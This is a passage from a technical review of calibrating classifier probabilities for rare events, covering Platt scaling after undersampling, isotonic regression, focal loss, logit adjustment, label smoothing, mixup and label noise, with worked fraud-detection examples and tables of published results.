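*An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that isotonic recalibration controls the ECE for yes-or-no outcomes in the limit of large held-out samples. However, a low ECE is easy to reach for a rare event anyway. Isotonic recalibration also can't correct a wrong ranking, because its map never decreases. In *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026), it greatly improved a simple regression model but failed on new data for one boosted model, because that model's ranking was too far from the true one.

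### Platt scaling after undersampling

Many developers apply Platt scaling to the raw output of a model trained on undersampled data. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove two theorems about this practice. For a base model whose output s is exactly right for the undersampled data, the true probability p satisfies

logit(p) = log β + logit(s).

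Platt scaling applied to a model's output probability s fits logit(p) = a·s + c, where p is the corrected probability. If the model is already perfectly calibrated, p should equal s, but logit(s) is not linear in s, so no choice of a and c achieves this for every output. Using logit(s) as the input removes the problem, because a = 1 and c = 0 then leave the probabilities unchanged.

In the bank's example, outputs of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 should become 1%, 8.3% and 50%. If a Platt curve on the output gets the first two right, it gives only 13% for the third. Even an output of 1 would become less than 14%, so the bank would badly underestimate the risk of its most suspicious payments.

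The other theorem covers a model that pulls its outputs towards 0.5, in such a way that the true probability in the undersampled data is σ(k(s − m)) for some constants k and m. If k is 10 and m is 0.5, for example, an output of 0.7 stands for a true 88%. Substituting this into the equation above gives

logit(p) = log β − km + k·s,

which is a straight line in s. Platt scaling on the raw output can then correct the model's own error and the undersampling at once. Random forests and boosted trees tend to pull probabilities towards 0.5, so this case has practical importance, although a real model's error will rarely follow the curve exactly.

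Phelps and colleagues then simulated datasets with known probabilities and four artificial base models. The table shows root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for a base rate of 2.1% and 100,000 held-out cases. The additive model in two of the rows replaces the straight line in Platt scaling with a smooth curve, which becomes straight when the data support a straight line.

| Correction | Perfect model | Pulls outputs towards 0.5 | Pushes outputs towards 0 or 1 | Nearly right on average, with noise |
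|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 0.00 | 1.30 | 5.69 | 0.54 |
| Platt on the output | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Platt on the logit | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Additive model on the output | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Additive model on the logit | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The exact formula is best for a perfect model, but its error exceeds the base rate when the model's outputs are too extreme. Isotonic regression gives the same result in the first three columns because it uses only the order of the outputs, which is the same in all three. The additive model on the logit is never far from the best method.

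The usual scores barely reflect these differences. For the perfect model, the Brier score was 0.02025 with Platt scaling on the output and 0.02024 with Platt scaling on the logit. The gap is small because an error of 0.31 percentage points adds only its square, about 0.00001, to the Brier score. Log loss separated the methods somewhat better, and Phelps and colleagues recommend it for choosing between them. They also warn that an analyst who applied Platt scaling on the output to all four models and compared the results would choose the model that pulls outputs towards 0.5 over the perfect one.

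Their test on real data supports the same conclusion, though it used only one dataset and one small neural network. The dataset, on types of forest cover, had 38,500 cases, 7.1% of them positive, and they kept about a tenth of the negatives for training. The total log loss on the test set was 493 for both methods that used the logit, 500 for the exact formula, 519 for isotonic regression and 523 for Platt scaling on the output.

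They recommend the additive model on the logit unless there is reason to think ordinary Platt scaling would have suited the model without undersampling. This advice is sensible when held-out positives are plentiful, but the simulation used artificial base models, three of which ranked every case perfectly, unlike any trained detector. For random forests, Phelps and colleagues expect beta calibration or a modified Platt scaling to work better than the exact formula, but they had not tested either on the wildfire data.

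### When few positives are held out

The simulation's 100,000 held-out cases included about 2,100 positives. At a base rate of 0.22%, the same number of cases includes only about 220 positives, and the results change. With a perfect base model, the error was 0.02 percentage points for Platt scaling on the logit, 0.05 for the additive model on the logit, and 0.08 for isotonic regression. The error for isotonic regression was more than a third of the average risk. With a million held-out cases, the error fell to about 0.006 percentage points for both Platt scaling and the additive model, and to 0.04 for isotonic regression.

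Isotonic regression is especially fragile when positives are scarce because every step above zero needs at least one positive, so ten held-out positives allow at most ten such steps. Every case that scores below the lowest positive gets a probability of exactly 0, and log loss becomes infinite if one of those cases turns out positive. If the highest-scoring held-out case is positive, isotonic regression assigns a probability of 1 to that score and everything above it. If that case's true risk was 30%, this happens by chance three times in ten. Cases on the same step also become tied, which can lose part of the ranking (*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, 2026). Platt scaling and beta calibration preserve the order.

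The number of positives should therefore determine how flexible the map is. With ten or twenty, a developer can reasonably estimate only a shift in the logit, keeping the slope a at 1 and fitting c. With 25 positives, the standard error of c is about 0.2, which is small enough to detect a twofold error in the odds. Estimating a takes more positives, and fitting a curve takes hundreds. The exact formula is the least flexible option, since it fixes c at log β and uses no held-out data.

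Holding out positives for recalibration also leaves fewer for training. A developer who sets aside ten of 50 positives loses a fifth of the information about the rare class. Cross-validation avoids some of this loss. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts, scores each part with a model trained on the other four, and fits the recalibration map to the combined scores, which cover all 50 positives. However, those scores come from models trained on slightly less data than the final model.

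### Many classes, some with no held-out examples

With hundreds of classes, there may be enough data overall but only a handful of held-out examples for each rare class. One remedy is to pool classes of similar frequency and fit one calibration map to the group. If 100 rare classes have four held-out examples each, a shift fitted to one class has a standard error of about 0.5 on the logit scale, compared with about 0.05 for a shared shift. Pooling helps only if the classes in the group are miscalibrated in the same way, which similar frequency doesn't guarantee.

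Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, use frequency in a different way. They fit one temperature T to all classes and then give class c its own temperature,

T_c = T + 0.1 × f_c,

where f_c is the class's frequency divided by that of the most common class. The most common class gets T + 0.1 and the rarest stays close to T, so the method lowers confidence mostly in common classes. It needs no extra examples of rare classes, because the only addition is the training frequencies. The ECEs were:

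| Training set | Ratio of commonest to rarest class | Uncorrected | One temperature | Frequency-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 18.0% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Places | 996 | 29.9% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet | 256 | 8.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% |

Ordinary temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement. The frequency term helped on all four, but by at most 1.4 points. Islam and colleagues chose its size, 0.1, by experiment.

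The method also has a technical weakness because it divides each class's logit by its own temperature. With several classes, a network's probabilities normally depend only on the differences between logits, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Separate temperatures break this rule. If a common class has a temperature of 2.1 and a rare one has 2.0, logits of 4 and 2 give the common class odds of 2.5 to 1 over the rare one. Logits of −1 and −3 describe the same prediction but give odds of 2.8 to 1. A single temperature of 2.0 gives 2.7 to 1 in both cases, so the frequency term lowers confidence in the common class in the first case and raises it in the second. The top logit is usually positive, which may be why the method mostly works as intended. Changing the temperatures also can't replace logit adjustment, which offsets logits by class frequency, when the class mix changes.

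At the extreme, a class has no held-out examples. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, study this problem for conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual procedure scores each held-out case as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class, then sets a threshold at roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. The set for a new case contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold. The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so a rare class can fall far short of it. Setting a separate threshold for each class would fix this, but that requires held-out examples of every class.

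Octadion and colleagues predict the missing threshold from the network's last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. Their method has four steps:

1. For each class with enough held-out examples, measure how far its own threshold lies from the shared one.
2. Fit a regression that predicts this offset from nine features of the class. They include the length of its weight row, its distance from the rows of similar classes and its frequency.
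3. Predict an offset for every class and shrink it, typically to about a tenth of its size.
4. Shift all thresholds by one common amount to restore the average of 90%.

In a test on 300 ImageNet classes with all their held-out examples deleted, the method raised coverage of the worst class, meaning the share of its cases whose prediction set contained the true class, by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0). Using the test labels would have raised it by 14.0 points. A method that borrows from classes of similar rarity gained nothing, which is evidence against pooling by frequency, at least for thresholds. Grouping classes by the same nine features gained 5.4 points, so the regression may be no better than a simple grouping.

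The test was easier than real use because the 300 classes had plenty of training images, so their weight rows were reliable. When Octadion and colleagues disturbed those rows as much as the rare classes in a plant-image dataset differ from common ones, the gain became a loss of 1.4 points. The method gained nothing on iNaturalist, another long-tailed dataset. No procedure can guarantee coverage for a class without held-out examples, and a detector of a single event has no other classes to borrow from.

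They also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even a method that used the test labels could not show an improvement in the worst class. The median class in the plant dataset has three test examples. Many comparisons on long-tailed data may therefore show no difference between methods simply because the test set is too small.

### The 2026 benchmarks

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, more than half of them on yes-or-no problems. It scored each method by how much it improved the Brier score on test data, not by the ECE, which ignores discrimination.

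On two-class problems, the best methods on average were beta calibration, Platt scaling on the logit, and the same Platt scaling with an added squared term. A smooth curve fitted with a roughness penalty came fourth. Platt scaling on the raw output made older tabular models worse, as Phelps and colleagues' theorem would suggest. Binning methods often lowered the ECE but worsened the Brier score. Isotonic regression improved when its steps were joined with straight lines. For older tabular models, no method consistently beat leaving the outputs unchanged. Recalibration helped newer tabular models more, and image classifiers most.

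Manokhin and Grønhaug also recalibrated their classifiers with five methods. On average, beta calibration lowered log loss by 13.7% and Venn–Abers prediction lowered it by 14.2%. Venn–Abers fits isotonic regression twice, once with the new case counted as negative and once as positive, and merges the two results, which avoids probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Plain isotonic regression lowered the average Brier score by 3.7% but slightly raised log loss, as one would expect if a few positives received probabilities at or near zero.

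The effect of recalibration differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Recalibration usually improved linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear classifier, but made CatBoost, a strong version of gradient boosting, worse. Part of the harm may come from the smaller training set, because Manokhin and Grønhaug took the recalibration cases out of the training data. A developer with few positives also loses training data this way, so any comparison should include the uncorrected model trained on all the data.

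Both rankings average over datasets regardless of base rate, so they are only indirect evidence about rare events. Counting wins on the Brier score is also a weak test when positives are scarce. In the simulation with a 2.1% base rate, the Brier scores of the two forms of Platt scaling differed by 0.00001, and on a test set of 10,000 cases chance alone would produce differences at least that large. Smooth maps with few parameters are still the safer choice for rare events, because they also did better in the simulations with few positives.

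*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) found that isotonic regression improved decisions more than any other recalibration method it tested, which seems to contradict the benchmarks. However, it measured the gain from better decisions at given cost thresholds, and a step function like the one isotonic regression produces can do well on that measure if it places cases on the correct side of the threshold. The paper also found that better recalibration soon stops improving decisions. Stacking a second model that uses the case's features as well as the score improved decisions more, but with boosted trees it took ten million times as much computing as isotonic regression.

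The limit arises because recalibration uses only the score. Suppose a model gives 8% to a group of payments, half with a true fraud risk of 1% and half with 15%. The 8% is calibrated because it matches the group's average risk, but no map from scores to probabilities can separate the two halves. With the costs used earlier, the bank checks all of the payments because 8% is above its 2% threshold. For each payment in the safer half, checking costs $19.80 on average and letting it through costs $9.80, so the bank loses $10 by checking.

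## Can a different training loss give better confidence on rare classes?

Recalibration can't recover a distinction that the model never learned. Changing the training loss affects what the model learns, so it can alter both the ranking of cases and the size of the scores. But many losses that developers use for rare classes are not proper, or are designed for a population in which all classes are equally common. A network that minimizes such a loss perfectly will still give the wrong probability, and you can calculate the error from the loss.

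### Focal loss

Object-detection researchers introduced focal loss in 2017 for images in which nearly every region is background. If a model gives probability p_t to a case's true class, the loss is

focal loss = −(1 − p_t)^γ log p_t.

With γ = 0, focal loss is log loss. With γ = 2, a case with p_t = 0.9 contributes 1% of its log loss, while a case with p_t = 0.1 contributes 81%.

For an event with true probability q and forecast p, the expected loss is

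−[ q(1−p)^γ log p + (1−q) p^γ log(1−p) ].

Let q be 10% and γ be 2. Forecasting the true 10% costs 0.187, while forecasting 31% costs 0.088. The factor p^γ nearly wipes out the loss on non-events when p is small, so the model gains by raising p. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. With two classes, the forecast that minimizes it is always closer to one half than the truth, unless the truth is 0, 50% or 100%. Solving for that forecast gives:

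| True probability | Forecast with γ = 1 | Forecast with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| 1% | 7.3% | 15% |
| 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 23% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the forecast p is small, the true probability is about (γ+1)p^(γ+1). With γ = 2, a bank that checks every payment scored above 2% would check payments with a true risk as low as 0.0024%. This error doesn't change the order of the cases, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

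Charoenphakdee and colleagues also derive the transformation that recovers the true probability:

q = h(p) / [h(p) + h(1−p)], where h(v) = v / [(1−v)^γ − γ(1−v)^(γ−1) v log v].

With γ = 2 and p = 0.15, h(0.15) is 0.124 and h(0.85) is 13.3, so q is 0.9%. The transformation has no parameters to fit, so it needs no held-out data. Some developers also multiply the loss by a class weight, which *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) calls the α-balanced version. If positives are weighted w times as heavily as negatives, the transformation returns odds w times too high, and dividing the odds by w corrects them.

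With two classes and γ = 2, the distortion is almost the same as dividing every true logit by 2.7, so temperature scaling can undo nearly all of it. The match is worse with more classes. In a three-class simulation, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that temperature scaling left a large gap, while their transformation left almost none.

With many classes, focal loss can instead understate the probability of the rarest one. Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026) prove in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* that focal loss lowers high probabilities and raises moderate ones, but can make very small ones even smaller. Suppose ten classes share almost all the probability equally and an eleventh has 0.1%. With γ = 2, the forecast that minimises focal loss gives the eleventh about 0.08%. The paper also shows that this never happens with two classes, so focal loss can make an ordinary two-class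 detector overstate a rare event's probability but not understate it.

### Why focal loss can still improve calibration

These results apply to a model that reaches the minimum of the expected loss. A large network instead fits its training cases too closely, and its logits keep growing. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) shows that focal loss slows this growth. In the last layer, each training case's gradient equals its log-loss gradient times the denominator of h. With γ = 3, the gradient for a case at p_t = 0.9 is 0.4% of its size under log loss, while the gradient for a case at 0.1 is 29% larger.

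The underconfidence caused by focal loss then partly cancels the network's overconfidence. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, explain this by splitting focal loss into two steps, a map that raises the model's confidence and a proper loss applied to the result. Training fits the raised probabilities to the training data, so the model's own outputs are underconfident on that data but closer to calibrated on new data.

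Mukhoti and colleagues measured the ECE of the top prediction for 11 combinations of dataset and network. Five of them, with γ = 3, were:

| Dataset | Log loss | Log loss, then temperature | Focal loss | Focal loss, then temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | 17.5% | 3.4% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | 4.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
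| 20 Newsgroups | 17.9% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Film reviews, two classes | 7.4% | 2.6% | 16.1% | 1.8% |

Focal loss made calibration worse on the film reviews, the only dataset with two classes, probably because it shrank the logits too much. The network trained with log loss needed a temperature of 1.8, which means its logits were 1.8 times too large. With two classes, focal loss with γ = 3 shrinks logits by a factor of about 3.6. Together, these effects would leave the logits half as large as they should be, which matches the temperature of 0.5 fitted after focal loss.

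The best γ therefore depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise be. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the best γ was 0 for a network with 8 layers, 1 for one with 20 layers and 2 for one with 110. When they cut the training data to a tenth, the best γ for the largest network rose to 3. On most of 30 further datasets, focal loss gave worse confidence than log loss until they applied the transformation. But the transformation assumes that the network has reached the minimum of the loss, and on the full CIFAR-10 data it worsened the calibration of the largest network.

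Mukhoti and colleagues' datasets have no rare class, so their focal loss results may not hold for rare events. Focal loss lowered calibration error on rare topics in Henning and colleagues' news stories, but their network was overconfident to begin with. A boosted tree model or a small network with a 1% base rate may not be overconfident, and focal loss would then make its average predicted risk many times too high.

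### Logit adjustment and balanced softmax

Logit adjustment uses class frequencies instead of the difficulty of each case. A network's logit for class c is z_c, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If π_c is the class's share of the training data, the developer computes the training loss from

exp(z_c + log π_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + log π_j)

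and drops the offset log π_c when the model is in use. *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2020) introduced this form as balanced softmax, and Xu and colleagues' offset differs from it only by a constant. In the other version, which *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives in a few lines, the developer trains with ordinary log loss and subtracts log π_c from each logit afterwards.

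Log loss is proper, so training drives the expression above towards the true probability of class c in the training mix. By Bayes' rule this is proportional to π_c times the probability of the input given the class. The two factors π_c cancel, and exp(z_c) ends up proportional to the probability of the input given the class. Without the offset, the outputs therefore suit equally common classes and overstate classes that are rare in use:

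| | No fraud | Stolen card | Fake merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all payments | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| True probability for one payment | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Output without the offset | 5% | 45% | 50% |

The rarest kind of fraud becomes the top prediction for a payment that is 90% likely to be legitimate. To convert the outputs back to probabilities, the bank multiplies each one by its class's share of payments in use and rescales the results to add up to one. Here 0.046 × 0.989, 0.452 × 0.01 and 0.502 × 0.001 rescale to about 90%, 9% and 1%. If the shares in use match those in training, the bank can leave the offset on instead.

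With the offset left on, a logistic regression with a free intercept gives exactly the same probabilities as it would with plain log loss, because the intercept absorbs log π_c. Any improvement in a network must therefore come from how training proceeds on limited data.

The conversion assumes prior shift, meaning that each class looks the same in training and use, and a model calibrated for its training mix. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions the first assumption, because a few training images represent a rare class poorly. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) treats the second as a condition its method must meet before adjusting the logits. In *Neural Prior Estimation*, Yavari and Moallem (2026) replace the class counts with an offset that a small extra layer learns from the network's features. Their method was competitive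 with ordinary logit adjustment on long-tailed CIFAR, but the offset varies from one input to the next, so the developer can't convert the outputs back using class shares alone and has to add the learned offset again for each case.

### Balanced softmax on limited data

In theory, the correct term to add is exactly log π_c. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) test whether this holds for networks trained on finite data. They add β log N_c instead, where N_c is the number of training cases in class c. Setting β = 1 gives balanced softmax.

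They first measured the bias of networks trained with ordinary log loss. On the training images, the average probability that a network gave to a rare class was 13% below the class's share on long-tailed ImageNet and 72% below it on CIFAR-100 at a 100-to-1 ratio. At the minimum of log loss with a free intercept, these averages would equal the class shares, so the networks had not reached that minimum. Early stopping or the penalty on large weights could explain the gap. Prior shift can cause low accuracy on a balanced test set, but it can't cause this shortfall, which is good evidence that some networks underestimate rare classes in the population they learned from.

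A larger β compensates for this. On Places, a long-tailed collection of scenes, raising β from 1.1 to 1.6 increased recall (the share of a class's images that the network identifies) from 20% to 29% on rare classes and reduced it from 35% to 31% on common ones. Average recall peaked at 30.7% with β = 1.3, and a value other than 1 was also best on most of the other datasets Zhu and colleagues used. They report the highest recall on the test images among the values they tried, so a developer should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

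They evaluate recall and don't measure calibration. By the derivation above, a network that minimized the loss would give outputs suited to a population in which each class's share is proportional to N_c^(1−β). On Places, where the most common class has 996 times as many training examples as the rarest, a β of 1.3 would suit the outputs to a population in which the rarest class is about eight times as common as the most common one. Multiplying each output by N_c^β and rescaling would undo this, but only to the extent that the network had fitted the training data, so the outputs would still need recalibration.

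### Label-aware smoothing and mixup

Label smoothing limits the growth of the logits by giving the true class a target below 1. *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2021) smooths common classes more, because it found the most overconfidence there. With K classes, a case of class y has a target of 1 − ε_y for its own class and ε_y/(K − 1) for each other class, and ε_y is larger for common classes. If ε is 0.4 for the most common class and 0.1 for the rarest, the loss is lowest when the network gives a clear case of the most common class a probability of 60% and a clear case of the rarest class a probability of 90%.

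On a detector, the same idea has a drastic effect. Let ε₀ be the smoothing for "no event" and ε₁ that for the event. The forecast that minimizes the loss is

p = ε₀ + (1 − ε₀ − ε₁) q.

Zhong and colleagues used a label smoothing factor of 0.3 for the most common class and 0 for the rarest on long-tailed ImageNet. A detector trained this way would give a probability of 30% to a case with no risk and 31% to a case with a true risk of 1%. The true risk is easy to calculate from the detector's probability, but when the risk is small, a small error in that probability becomes a large relative error in the result.

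Mixup trains on blends of cases. It draws two training cases and a random weight λ, and creates

x = λx_i + (1−λ)x_j, y = λy_i + (1−λ)y_j.

SMOTE also blends inputs, but only within the rare class, and it labels every blend positive. Mixup blends across classes, so a picture that is 90% cat and 10% dog gets a target of 90% cat and 10% dog. The network can then no longer keep lowering its loss by making its logits larger. The average label also stays at the base rate, so mixup does not inflate a rare event's average predicted probability as label smoothing does.

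Zhong and colleagues tested mixup on long-tailed ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. They tried it alone and with two methods that train the whole network first and then adjust its last layer on class-balanced samples. One method retrains the layer, and the other only rescales each class's weights. The ECEs on the balanced test set were:

| Method | No mixup | Mixup in first stage | Mixup in second stage | Mixup in both |
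|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.7% | 8.0% | | |
| Retrained last layer | 9.0% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Rescaled class weights | 4.9% | 2.2% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

Mixup barely changed the accuracy of ordinary training (45.7% and 45.5%). It reduced the ECE less on larger networks, from 13.7% to 10.1% with 101 layers and from 14.5% to 10.2% with 152. Adjusting the last layer on balanced samples also reduced the ECE without mixup, as expected with a balanced test set. In the last row, using mixup in both stages was worse than not using it, probably because the first stage had already removed the overconfidence.

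Their full method combines mixup in the first training stage, label-aware smoothing and an update of the network's normalization layers. On CIFAR-100 with a 100-to-1 class imbalance, its ECE was 4.8%, compared with 22.5% for rescaled weights with mixup, and it raised accuracy from 44% to 47%. On iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species, it was underconfident and had an ECE of 7.7%, compared with 1.8% for retraining the last layer with mixup.

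Zhong and colleagues did not compare their method with temperature scaling. Results already described suggest that the outcome would depend on the held-out data used to fit the temperature. On CIFAR-100 at the same ratio, Islam and colleagues' single temperature did about as well as the full method. On CIFAR-10, Chen and Su's single temperature did much worse than the full method's 3.7%, but they fitted it to long-tailed data and tested it on balanced data.

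Later work found that Zhong and colleagues' model still favoured some classes. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) averages a model's predictions to estimate the class shares it implies, then divides the predictions by these shares instead of by the training counts. This raised the accuracy of Zhong and colleagues' model by 0.35 points on long-tailed ImageNet and 0.48 on iNaturalist. The gains are small, and higher accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't show that the probabilities improved.

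### A low ECE from uninformative predictions

Sarkar's ten-class comparison at a 30-to-1 training ratio included several of these losses. The averages over five runs were:

| Loss | Balanced accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 0.16 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.042 |
| Balanced softmax | 0.63 | 1.13 | 0.52 | 0.051 |
| Class weights | 0.63 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.058 |
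| Larger margins for rare classes | 0.61 | 1.66 | 0.72 | 0.376 |

Ordinary training has the lowest ECE, but its predictions are the near-uniform ones mentioned earlier. The problem is visible in its log loss and Brier score, which are almost the same as those from predicting 10% for every class (a log loss of 2.30 and a Brier score of 0.90, summed over classes).

The table is weaker evidence against ordinary log loss than it appears, because Sarkar kept the version of each network with the lowest log loss on a roughly balanced validation set. A network that had learned only the class shares in the training data would score about 2.8 on that set, worse than the 2.3 of a uniform forecast. Selecting this way therefore favours a nearly untrained network, which would explain the uniform predictions. A fairer test would be to train with ordinary log loss, select on data with the same class mix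 as the training data, and subtract log π_c before testing.

### Special losses against plain log loss with recalibration

In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests on balanced data, log loss followed by temperature scaling had a lower ECE than uncorrected focal loss with γ = 3 in 8 of 11 tests. But focal loss with a γ that varied from case to case, also followed by temperature scaling, beat log loss with temperature scaling in all 11. In a smaller test by Sarkar on images of digits, networks trained with five different losses had ECEs of 3.8% to 5.5% before temperature scaling and 2.1% to 2.4% after it, with log loss lowest both times.

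A special loss is a poor substitute for recalibration, but it can be a useful step before it when a large network overfits. It helps mainly by improving ranking or reducing errors that recalibration can't fix. A developer can check for this by recalibrating the models trained with and without the special loss on the same held-out cases, then comparing their log loss on a test set with the natural class mix. For logistic regression, or any model that is already close to calibrated, the special loss has little to improve and still distorts the predicted probabilities.

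A shortage of held-out positives isn't a reason to use a special loss either. Choosing γ, β or ε to improve calibration requires held-out positives, just as fitting a temperature does, and a poor choice can make the predicted probability of a rare event many times too high. When positives are that scarce, it is safer to train with ordinary log loss and a penalty on large weights, then fit a single shift in the logit. If a network needs balanced softmax to learn the rare class at all, the developer should add the training offset back to the logits before fitting that shift.

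## What do wrong labels do to confidence in a rare class?

Training, recalibration and testing all rely on labels, and some labels are wrong. An investigator may mark an honest payment as fraud, and a radiologist may overlook a tumour. A simple model of these errors is class-conditional label noise, in which the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Its two parameters are the false-positive rate a, the share of true negatives labelled positive, and the detection rate b, the share of true positives labelled positive.

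Take a group of cases with a true probability q. The positives are a share q of the group and supply bq positive labels, while the negatives supply a(1−q). Adding the two gives

noisy probability = a(1−q) + bq = a + (b − a)q.

Log loss is proper, so with enough data a model trained on these labels learns the noisy probability instead of the true one. As long as b is larger than a, the noisy probability rises with the true one, so cases keep the same ranking. But their probabilities change, because the noisy probability always stays between a and b.

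### Why the same error rates do more harm when the event is rare

Suppose 1% of cases are positive, and the labeller gives a positive label to 1% of negatives (a) and 90% of positives (b). Of 10,000 cases, 90 of the 100 positives and 99 of the 9,900 negatives get a positive label, so only 90 of the 189 positive labels, or 48%, are right. The arithmetic is the same as for alarms, with the labeller as the detector. The table shows the results for other base rates with the same error rates.

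| True base rate | Wrong labels, share of all | Base rate according to the labels | Positive labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 45.5% | 99% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8% |

The balanced dataset has five times as many wrong labels as the one with a 1% base rate, but they do far less harm. Someone using the balanced dataset probably applies a cutoff near 50%. A probability of 50% under the noisy labels corresponds to a true probability of 55%, so only cases with true probabilities between 50% and 55% end up on the wrong side of the cutoff.

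The important cutoffs for a rare event are low, where the noise dominates. A case with a true probability of 0.1% gets a noisy probability of 1.1%. The bank that checks payments scored above 2% would check every payment with a true risk above 1.1%. If a were 2% instead of 1%, every payment would score at least 2%, and the bank would have to check them all.

Undersampling multiplies every case's odds by the same number, so a constant shift in the logit can correct for it. That correction doesn't work for this noise, which multiplies the odds by 11 at a true probability of 0.1%, by 1.9 at 1%, and by about a half at 90%.

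The same formula applies to a test set. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) points out that an excess of positive labels may mean that the model's probabilities are too low or that the labeller says "positive" too readily. A larger test set does not separate the two. If a perfect model assigns a probability of 0.1% to each case in a large group, 1.1% of the cases will have positive labels, and the model will seem to understate the risk by a factor of 11. Recalibrating it on such labels would raise its correct 0.1% to 1.1%.

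Class-conditional noise leaves the best ranking unchanged but distorts the probability values, which are all a recalibration map learns. This may explain a finding by Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis on medical images, that label noise harms calibration methods more than it harms training.

### Events that nobody recorded

Sometimes nearly all the label errors are positives recorded as negatives. Victims don't report every fraud, operators don't log every fault, and many people with diabetes have no diagnosis, as Bekker and Davis (2018) note in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Positive labels are then reliable, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a case is negative. Researchers therefore call the remaining cases unlabelled instead of negative, and the task positive-unlabelled learning.

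With a at zero, the formula reduces to

noisy probability = b × true probability.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied a model trained to tell labelled cases from unlabelled ones. The probability that a case has a label is the probability that it is positive times the probability that a positive like it gets a label. They assume that the second probability is the same constant, b, for every positive, so the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. They proved that dividing the model's score by b then gives the true probability that a case is positive.

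Suppose the bank learns of 30% of its frauds. A payment with a score of 1% has a true risk of 3.3%, and the bank should check everything that scores above 0.6%, not 2%. If that payment has already gone through without a fraud report, its risk is a little lower. The chance that it is an unreported fraud is

[(1−b)/b] × [s/(1−s)],

where s is the score, and this comes to 2.4%.

### Estimating the constant

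The bank doesn't know that it learns of 30% of its frauds, so it has to estimate b. Elkan and Noto observe that a case certain to be positive has a score of exactly b, so they propose averaging the scores of the labelled positives in a held-out set. The highest score would also work in principle, but it depends on one case and so varies more. The scores must be calibrated as probabilities of having a label, which often requires a step such as Platt scaling.

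An example of the method uses 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, with each class drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution and 20% of the positives labelled. The estimate of b from only 20 labelled validation cases was 0.1928.

The estimate was good because the classes in that example hardly overlapped, so almost every positive had a true probability near 1. The proof assumes that every labelled case is certain to be positive given its features, which is usually false for rare events. If labelling is random, the average score of the labelled positives is b times the average true probability among positives, and that average probability can be small.

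The perfect model from the section on checking calibration gives 0.30 to 2% of cases and 0.002 to the rest, so its average prediction among positives is about 0.23. If b is 0.3, Elkan and Noto's estimate of b is 0.3 × 0.23, or about 0.07. Dividing by this estimate instead of 0.3 makes every probability 4.4 times too high, so cases with a true risk of 30% get an estimated probability of 132%. The estimated base rate is 3.5%, while the true one is 0.8%.

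No estimator can separate the fraud rate from the detection rate without further assumptions. Labels on 0.24% of payments could mean a fraud rate of 0.8% with 30% detected, or a rate of 0.27% with 90% detected. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that the usual assumptions choose between such explanations by attributing as many missing labels as possible to a low labelling rate. Bekker and Davis list these assumptions by strength. The strongest is that the classes do not overlap, and a weaker one is that some identifiable group of cases is purely positive.

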